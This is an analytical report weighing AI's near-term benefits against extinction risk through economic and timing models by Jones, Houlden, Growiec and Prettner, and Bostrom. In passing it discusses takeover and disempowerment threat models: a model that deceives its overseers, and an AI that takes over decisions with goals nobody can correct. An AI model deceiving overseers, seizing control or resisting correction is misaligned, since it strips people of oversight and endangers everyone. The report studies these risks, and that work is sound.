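# Near-Term AI Benefits and Long-Term AI Safety: Do They Trade Off, or Can They Be Sequenced?

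## The three goals and the ways they can relate

People have three goals for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most want it to make the world richer and healthier, some want it to help people overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence, and nearly everyone wants to survive its arrival. The dispute over "near-term benefits" and "long-term safety" is about whether these goals conflict. Caution over the most powerful systems might lead to deaths that those systems could have prevented, while haste might cause a disaster that makes the other goals impossible. But people may be able to achieve all three goals if they pursue them in the right order.

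Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

### Abundance, transcendence and survival

Abundance means large, widely felt gains in income, health and goods produced by AI. Its best-known description is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His central claim is that AI could raise the rate of discovery in biology at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps half or more of the field's progress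 comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and often they could have made them much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei infers that discovery is limited by a shortage of talent, which AI could supply. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

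The results Amodei expects include preventing nearly all natural infectious disease and cutting cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 of output per person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take about ten years, ignoring population growth. Amodei calls all of this educated guesswork, and he is less confident about the economics than the biology.

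Transcendence means using AI to move people past present human limits, through radical life extension, enhancement, uploading or merger with machines. This goal predates modern AI. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) looked forward to "overcoming aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". It also supported individuals' freedom to use life-extension therapies, aids to memory and concentration, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. *Transhumanist Values*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes human nature as a "work-in-progress" and includes superintelligent machines among transhumanism's themes.

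The clearest test of where abundance stops and transcendence starts comes from a critic, the Smith College philosopher Levin (2024), who singles out the ambition to raise cognitive ability and lifespan far beyond any recognisable human ceiling. By that test, a drug that helps more people reach ninety in good health belongs to abundance, while one that helps them reach three hundred belongs to transcendence. Amodei's essay has elements of both. He expects lifespans to double to about 150, after which people might reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years fast enough for them to live as long as they like. He leaves out uploading minds into software because he thinks it probably lies beyond his ten-year window.

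Survival means getting through the arrival of advanced AI without extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* expresses this goal and calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) dates the statement to 30 May 2023 and lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

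The signatories' side of the debate fears more than extinction. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) adds permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters. A single system might seize power suddenly, or people might gradually hand over their economic and political functions until they cannot take them back. Extinction and disempowerment both count as existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. There is no agreed way to measure existential risk from AI. Amadori and colleagues, two of whom work for the advocacy group ControlAI, repeat a list of personal estimates from Wikipedia that runs from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through 10 to 25 per cent (Amodei, who includes deliberate misuse) and 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to more than 95 per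 cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). All four have worked on AI for many years, so ignorance of the subject does not explain the spread.

The same person can hold more than one of the three goals. Amodei wrote the essay on abundance and also signed the extinction statement. Baily and colleagues list reducing existential risks among their urgent priorities, alongside preserving life and health. People disagree over how much of one goal they would give up for another, and how soon they think they will have to choose.

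### What "near-term" and "long-term" used to mean

For years writers divided these concerns into near-term and long-term. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the split to the field's early disappointments. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When human-level AI failed to appear, most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks and came to regard talk of general intelligence as disreputable. Interest returned in the 2010s with the success of deep learning and with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Baum calls the near-term faction presentists and the long-term faction futurists. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, on the presentist side, suggested in 2016 that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention. Allan Dafoe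 and Stuart Russell replied that it could.

Both sides of that exchange could assume that general AI was a long way off, and so could governments. In October 2016 a White House technology committee judged that it would not arrive "for at least decades". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a research institute concerned with AI risk, reproduces the committee's reasoning that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on later ones. This reasoning is sensible if general AI is decades away but much weaker if it is only a few years away, since some measures, such as halting the development of a powerful system, make sense only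 if the fears have some basis.

The labels also hid differences unrelated to timing. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) separated four questions that the labels combine: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality for generations, making it near-term in capability but long-term in impact. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already called the supposed disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), and Stix and Maas looked for policies on which both communities could work together in *Bridging the gap* (2021).

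Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By June 2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström, a mathematician who works mainly on the safety side, argues that calling something "long-term" is confusing when many leading experts think it may happen this decade, and he would drop the term. Amodei's timetable gives another reason to drop it. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though perhaps much later, and expected its medical benefits over the following 5 to 10 years. On that schedule, the "long-term" danger would arrive before most of the "near-term" medical benefits.

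Later measurements give some idea of the pace. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, at the edge of what its tests can measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

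### Four relations between goals

Two of the goals may be independent. Amodei points out that a malaria vaccine people need only once is far easier to distribute than a treatment they need for every infection. Distributing such a vaccine doesn't change the odds of losing control of a superintelligence, as long as no one had to build a superintelligence to invent it.

The goals may help each other. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects arguments that abundance would make peace more attractive. If AI multiplies the world's resources many times over, a rival gains little by fighting for a larger share and risks a great deal. The argument holds only if rivals care more about what they have than about being ahead, and if attacking would bring them heavy losses. The essay also raises the concern that rivals might scramble for position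 just before the abundance arrives.

The goals may conflict. Suppose a company has a model that can design new medicines, and it spends six months checking whether the model deceives its overseers. Some patients die who would have lived if the company had released the model immediately. If the company skips the checks, everyone is exposed to whatever risks the checks would have caught. Häggström describes a camp of "accelerationists", including the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, who see such delays as the main AI-related threat to human flourishing. The goals can also compete for attention and money. Häggström notes that if the total available for work on AI's effects is fixed, more for one part means less for another, but if concern about one part increases the total, both can gain. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

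The goals may instead form a sequence, in which reaching one helps achieve the next. People propose different orders. In some of the visions in the *Mapping* essay, humanity first secures itself against existential risk and leaves the larger decisions about the future until people understand them better. In Amodei's remark about escape velocity, medicine comes before transcendence, because a lifespan of 150 would keep people alive long enough to benefit from whatever came next.

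The same two goals can conflict this year and help each other in twenty years. Abundance and transcendence both require survival, but humanity can survive while poor and mortal, as it has for most of its history. This is a reason to put survival first, but not a decisive one, because people who die of old age during a long wait will never experience abundance or transcendence.

### What a sequence has to get right

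The *Mapping* essay finds that hopeful visions of the future tend to describe the outcome but skip the transition, a dangerous period in which AI is advancing and nobody has yet settled who holds power. Any staged plan has to cover that period. The three conditions below are this report's own framing, and a plan needs to meet all of them.

The first stage has to be reachable without triggering the next, a condition this report calls separability. Abundance is separable from superintelligence if people can get most of it from systems that do not threaten survival. AlphaFold, a narrow program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that such systems can produce some medical progress. Amodei uses AlphaFold as a proof of principle, but he envisions a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, in a system that is equally strong at programming and mathematics.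 A system like that could presumably do AI research too, and Amadori and colleagues report a common expectation that progress would speed up sharply once AI did most of that research. Amodei's version of abundance is therefore not obviously separable from superintelligence.

Developers must also be able to stop at the end of the stage, which is the condition of holding. Stopping at a safe point does little good if competitors continue past it. Häggström observes that the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement and kept racing. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, but a pause by one company is far from a worldwide stop. The requirements for holding also vary by plan. A plan that stops at narrow medical tools, for example, has to restrain everyone who might build something more general, for as long as the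 stage lasts.

Finally, the first stage must not foreclose the later ones. Extinction is the extreme case of foreclosure. In a milder case, a government that gained overwhelming power to prevent a catastrophe might never give it up. The *Mapping* essay says "security first" assumes, among other things, that the institutions that keep options open must not lock anything in themselves.

A sequence that meets all three conditions is possible, but it may still be unwise. For example, it could be so slow that most people now alive would die before it was completed.

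### Whose losses count

How bad that would be depends on whose interests count. If the world waits thirty years for safer AI, humanity keeps its chance of very long lives, but a woman who is eighty today almost certainly loses hers. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so a loss like hers matters a great deal. Bostrom argues from this view when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist later. Baum derives it from a principle of equality. If all human lives matter equally, then arguably future lives do too, and there could be far more of them than there are people today. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is that all those future lives would never happen, and a thirty-year delay is a small loss by comparison.

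Both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view can favour caution. Someone who cares only about existing people can have a strong reason to wait, depending on how large the danger is and how much waiting would reduce it. Häggström still accepts the argument from future generations but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, because a simpler argument is that AI may kill the people alive now, within years.

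To compare a one-time danger with deaths that occur every year, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of dying, or of a catastrophe, given survival so far. A person with a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent has about a 61 per cent chance of living another fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of living another hundred. For that person, a single gamble with a 20 per cent chance of death carries the same risk as about 22 years of ordinary life. For a healthy young adult in a rich country, whose hazard rate is closer to 0.1 per cent, the same gamble is equivalent to about 223 years at that rate. For someone in their late eighties, whose rate is about 10 per cent, it is equivalent to roughly two. These figures are only illustrations, because real hazard rates rise with age, but differences like these are why two people who care only about their own survival could disagree about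 how long to wait.

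## How much extinction risk economic growth is worth

Hazard rates are enough to compare one risk of death with another, but comparing a risk of death with a rise in income also requires a dollar value for a year of life. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year comes to about $250,000. The average person spends about $40,000 a year on goods and services, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

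The Stanford economist Charles Jones used that figure in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024) to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He wanted to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, not to settle whether to shut AI down.

### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone. The planner can run a powerful AI for T years and then switch it off. Each year of running makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the algebra simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets in a year from consuming c, and let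 death count as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

where N is the population and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. N and ρ multiply everything equally, so they have no effect on the best T.

One more year of AI costs a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should keep going while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

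v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American today, and it rises as people get richer because they would lose more by dying and benefit less from extra money.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. The planner uses the AI only if the risk is below about 1.67 per cent a year.

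Jones says both values of δ are "completely made up". The example is useful because it shows how sharply the answer changes between them, and no one can currently measure annual extinction risk to within a percentage point.

### Why γ matters so much

How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the risk aversion coefficient, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. Economists call the first case log utility, because utility then rises with the logarithm of consumption. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, Jones gets these results:

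| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10 per cent a year. Growing for that long carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. By comparison, American income per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 per cent.

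This is because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. For γ = 2, Jones's formula is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so a person's utility is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich they become. Unlimited wealth would make life at most one-sixth better, so it could never justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death. Log utility has no ceiling, and a 55-fold rise in consumption takes it from 6 to 10. A two-thirds chance of surviving with a utility of 10 averages 6.7, which is better than a guaranteed 6. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business executives, Jones (2025) explained the intuition for the ceiling more simply by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

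Most estimates put γ above 1, which favours caution. The height of the ceiling is less certain. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Tom Houlden, 2024), a post that extends Jones's model, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling, since someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines or electronics. Jones holds the ceiling fixed, so if AI invents things that people today could not buy at any price, his results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 understate what growth is worth.

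### Unlimited income and longer lives

In the second half of the paper, Jones avoids having to guess δ. The planner now makes a single choice, to adopt AI permanently or never, and adoption carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones solves for the cutoff, the largest risk worth taking:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and people die at a rate of 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is either 10 per cent a year or infinite, an economic singularity that delivers unlimited consumption at once. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, on top of mortality and after allowing for births.

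| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. At γ = 2, even infinite income justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Reaching the ceiling on utility would justify a risk of one in seven if income otherwise stayed flat, but ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting.

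Halving mortality has a much larger effect. At γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, it raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If people die of ordinary causes at rate m and AI kills everyone at rate δ, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T). That probability depends only on the sum of the two rates, so lowering m by a percentage point offsets raising δ by one. Extra income adds less and less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life at a given standard of living is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting.

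With 1 per cent discounting and 1 per cent mortality, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life, to someone already near the ceiling. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A three-quarters chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent even without any gain in income.

The case for taking the risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. If AI halved mortality and left growth at its usual 2 per cent, Jones's formula would give a cutoff of about 26 per cent at γ = 2. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent but didn't improve health, the cutoff would be 4.9 per cent. (In his 2025 talk, Jones gave an even lower figure of 2 per cent or less for growth alone, at γ of 2 or 3.) A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers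 whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. By these cutoffs, a risk of that size would be worth accepting to halve mortality, but not for faster growth alone.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that the medicine arrives as soon as the planner adopts AI. If it took twenty years, the 25 per cent above would fall to about 18. The second is that only the dangerous system can supply the medicine. If a safer system could also halve mortality, only the extra income could justify the larger risk.

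Jones also puts more weight on the future by lowering the discount rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. The rate can be negative because it is net of births. Without the medical gains, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, since extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With those gains, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Much of that rise comes from holding the birth rate constant while fewer people die, so that the population grows faster for ever and the planner counts nearly all of the additional people. Jones therefore gives a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The acceptable risk is then lower, but still 50 per cent.

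### Growing without AI, and waiting for safer AI

Jones's planner has poor alternatives to taking the gamble. In the first model, stopping the AI also stops growth. The planner cannot wait for a safer system in either model, although Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

Houlden relaxes both restrictions by letting the economy grow at 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off and spreading the danger over the years the AI runs. In the case closest to Jones's 40-year example, with γ at 1.01, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer switches the AI on. The change matters less when AI growth is very fast, because people get so rich while the AI is running that 2 per cent growth afterwards adds little.

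He then considers a six-month pause before deployment. He assumes AI growth of 30 per cent and a starting risk of 1 per cent a year, which the pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 per cent. When the pause is not worthwhile, it delays the benefits of growth for too little safety, and the losses are around 0.4 per cent.

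Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.6, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27. In his original results, a pause was worthwhile only when safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he announced that an error in the code had led it to select choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile, so the zeros in the original table are not evidence against pausing.

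These calculations assume that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden doubts that a pause would do so without investment in safety research. He also notes that his model omits another benefit of waiting, the chance to learn how dangerous the AI is before making an irreversible choice. Bostrom has modelled how long people alive today should wait, and other economists have modelled growth that makes a society rich enough to pay for its own safety.

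### Danger that arrives later

An AI might seem safe when people adopt it and become dangerous decades afterwards. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for this. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to take over important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold back growth. With probability p₃ the AI is misaligned from the start, and everyone dies. If it is aligned at first, there is a probability p₄ that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change, and this leads to extinction later. Given a takeover, the total probability of doom is

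p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄

If both probabilities are 10 per cent, the total is 19 per cent.

In the main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent. With log utility, the planner accepts up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With γ = 2, the limit is about one in 100,000. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner with log utility builds the AI if humanity would have at least 42 years left, while the planner with γ = 2 requires at least 379 years. If the danger keeps rising as people get richer, the planner with γ = 2 never builds it.

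The limit of one in 100,000 is several thousand times stricter than Jones's 4.9 per cent, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas the figure regulators use implies about six. Putting six into Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8 per cent, so their results for γ = 2 are a poor guide to how cautious people should be. Their results for log utility are less distorted, because the same starting point then makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption.

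They also leave out the medical gains that matter most in Jones's model. They accept that lower mortality would favour building the AI, but reply that other extinction risks, such as asteroids and pandemics, are small compared with the risk from AI. That may be true, but the gains in Jones's model come from preventing ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which kill about 1 per cent of the model's population every year, however small the other extinction risks are.

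### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even if companies are going to build advanced AI, people can pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with log utility, a planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because, in an economy growing at 30 per cent a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years even after this cut. The calculation assumes that the money removes the risk completely.

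Jones (2025) asks how much to spend when money removes only part of the risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is at least 5 per cent of GDP a year.

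Jones's baseline assumes that AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent, ten years from now, and that half of that risk cannot be removed. Spending an entire year's GDP on reducing the risk would remove half of the rest. The planner cares only about people already alive, and γ is 2. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is zero in about a third of them, mostly because the risk is small or the spending does little.

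The baseline result is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 to each of them. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending in calculating the safety gained but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost. This also affects the simulations. If the costs were counted over all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero.

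A smaller budget is easier to defend. In his 2025 talk, Jones suggested spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP. That is roughly $300 per person, so a year of spending is worth the money if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness, it would achieve that reduction if the initial risk were about 2.5 per cent or higher. The surveyed researchers' medians of 5 and 10 per cent are above that threshold, but Jones's own baseline of 1 per cent is below it. The first $100 billion might also achieve more than his formula implies, since few people have worked on the problem. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

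Jones has kept to his conclusion. In the published chapter based on the draft, he says that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, and Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The claim that spending should be much higher than it is now needs much weaker assumptions than the 1 per cent figure.

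### One planner, and a death worth zero

In all of these models, one planner chooses for everyone, but people with different incomes would accept different risks. With γ = 2 and AI growth of 10 per cent, Jones's formula implies that the average American should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.67 per cent. Someone with half the average consumption should accept up to 4 per cent, because extra money is worth more to them. Someone with twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8 per cent. These figures assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate. A poor person whose income did not grow would have no reason to accept any risk.

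Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of AI companies, who decide how much risk to take, are probably less averse to risk than most people, and that competition may push them into gambles they would rather avoid. Jones adds that the companies would bear only part of the harm from the risks they impose on everyone else. He raises the possibility of taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. A planner's cutoff for acceptable risk can help us judge what companies do, but it does not predict how much risk they will take.

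The models also assume that misaligned superintelligence would kill people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises this literature for taking that for granted. If only half of misaligned systems were deadly, a 10 per cent chance of misalignment would mean a 5 per cent chance of extinction, and the risk from more projects would fall below Jones's cutoffs.

Valuing death at zero has the opposite effect, because it treats extinction as exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. A 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is then equivalent to a certainty that 10 per cent of people die. Jones acknowledges that many people would regard the chance of extinction as worse, since extinction would also end every family, culture and project that individuals normally leave behind. If they regard extinction as twice as bad as losing their own remaining years, the benefit-to-risk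 ratio needed to justify running the AI at today's consumption rises from 6 to 12 in Jones's first example. The actual ratio is 10, so the planner would never switch the AI on, even with log utility and a risk of 1 per cent a year.

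## What waiting costs people alive today

Jones found that longer lives could justify far more extinction risk than higher incomes could, but his planner could not wait for a safer system. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that option. He leaves income aside and looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, so many would die during a delay, but waiting also gives safety researchers time to make the launch less dangerous.

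Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a risky bypass now or wait for a more skilful surgeon and perhaps die first. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is misleading because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, but people who forgo superintelligence will still die of old age.

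### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never build it. If they never build it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If they launch it and it works, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years (one divided by the death rate).

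If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it gives an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 97.1 per cent.

That break-even risk is so high because Bostrom assumes that the AI stops ageing. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33.3 per cent. He calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and he ignores uploading. But he also assumes, as Jones does, that everyone gets the medicine at once, which is optimistic.

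### When to launch

The timing model lets people wait. They die at a rate m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances, so after t years it is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Someone alive today can then expect this many more years if the launch happens at time t:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

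The term before the plus sign is the years lived before launch. The term after it is the chance of living until launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years that follow.

The best date comes from weighing one more year of waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by r × p, and people also get a year of ordinary life, which is worth m₁ when the unit is a full 1,400-year life. Meanwhile a fraction m₀ of them die, and each loses a (1 − p) chance of that long life. The gain equals the loss when r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p), so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

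p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Take m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, a starting risk of 50 per cent, and safety research that removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The threshold is 18.6 per cent, and the risk takes about 9.4 years to fall that far. Bostrom's formula gives these results for other dates:

| Launch | Chance of living until launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
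|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| After 9.4 years | 79% | 18.6% | 910 years |
| After 20 years | 61% | 6.1% | 813 years |
| After 30 years | 47% | 2.1% | 668 years |
| Never | – | – | 40 years |

For people alive today, waiting thirty years for an almost safe launch is slightly worse than launching now with a 50% chance of extinction, because more than half of them would die before the launch. The best date is not sharply defined, though. Waiting twenty years instead of nine reduces life expectancy by about a tenth and the chance of extinction by two-thirds.

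In the model, a starting risk of 5 per cent is already below the threshold, so the best choice is to launch at once. The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk or the date, so a planner who repeats the calculation every year has no reason to keep postponing.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many other combinations. These are some of the waits, by starting risk and by how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year:

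| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

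(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. That looks like a misprint, since Bostrom's own formula gives 31.)

When safety research progresses slowly, an immediate launch can be best even if the risk is 50 per cent. If a year of research removes only 1 per cent of that risk, the risk falls by half a percentage point, while ordinary deaths that year reduce people's chance of a long life by 1.25 points. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits are best when the risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

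### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times. The break-even risk in the launch-or-never model drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. In the main timing example, the recommended wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. The change is much larger when safety research is slow. With a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress a year, for instance, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

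Superintelligence might also make life better. If each year after launch is twice as good as a year now, the wait in the main example falls to 6.7 years. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, people with a 3 per cent discount rate should still wait 3.6 years, until the risk fell to about 34 per cent. With so much to gain, only the chance of getting it matters, and waiting improves that chance for the first few years.

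If life after launch is much better than life before it, discounting can instead favour launching sooner, because delay postpones the better years. If life became twice as good, the wait would be about 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, yet someone who counted only expected years would be indifferent. Like Jones, he uses a coefficient γ, but he applies it to the total of a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years and Jones applies it to yearly consumption, so their values are not comparable. Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, based on studies in health economics, which makes a life twice as long worth about 1.67 times as much. A person with that γ would refuse the coin toss, because half of 1.67 is less than 1.

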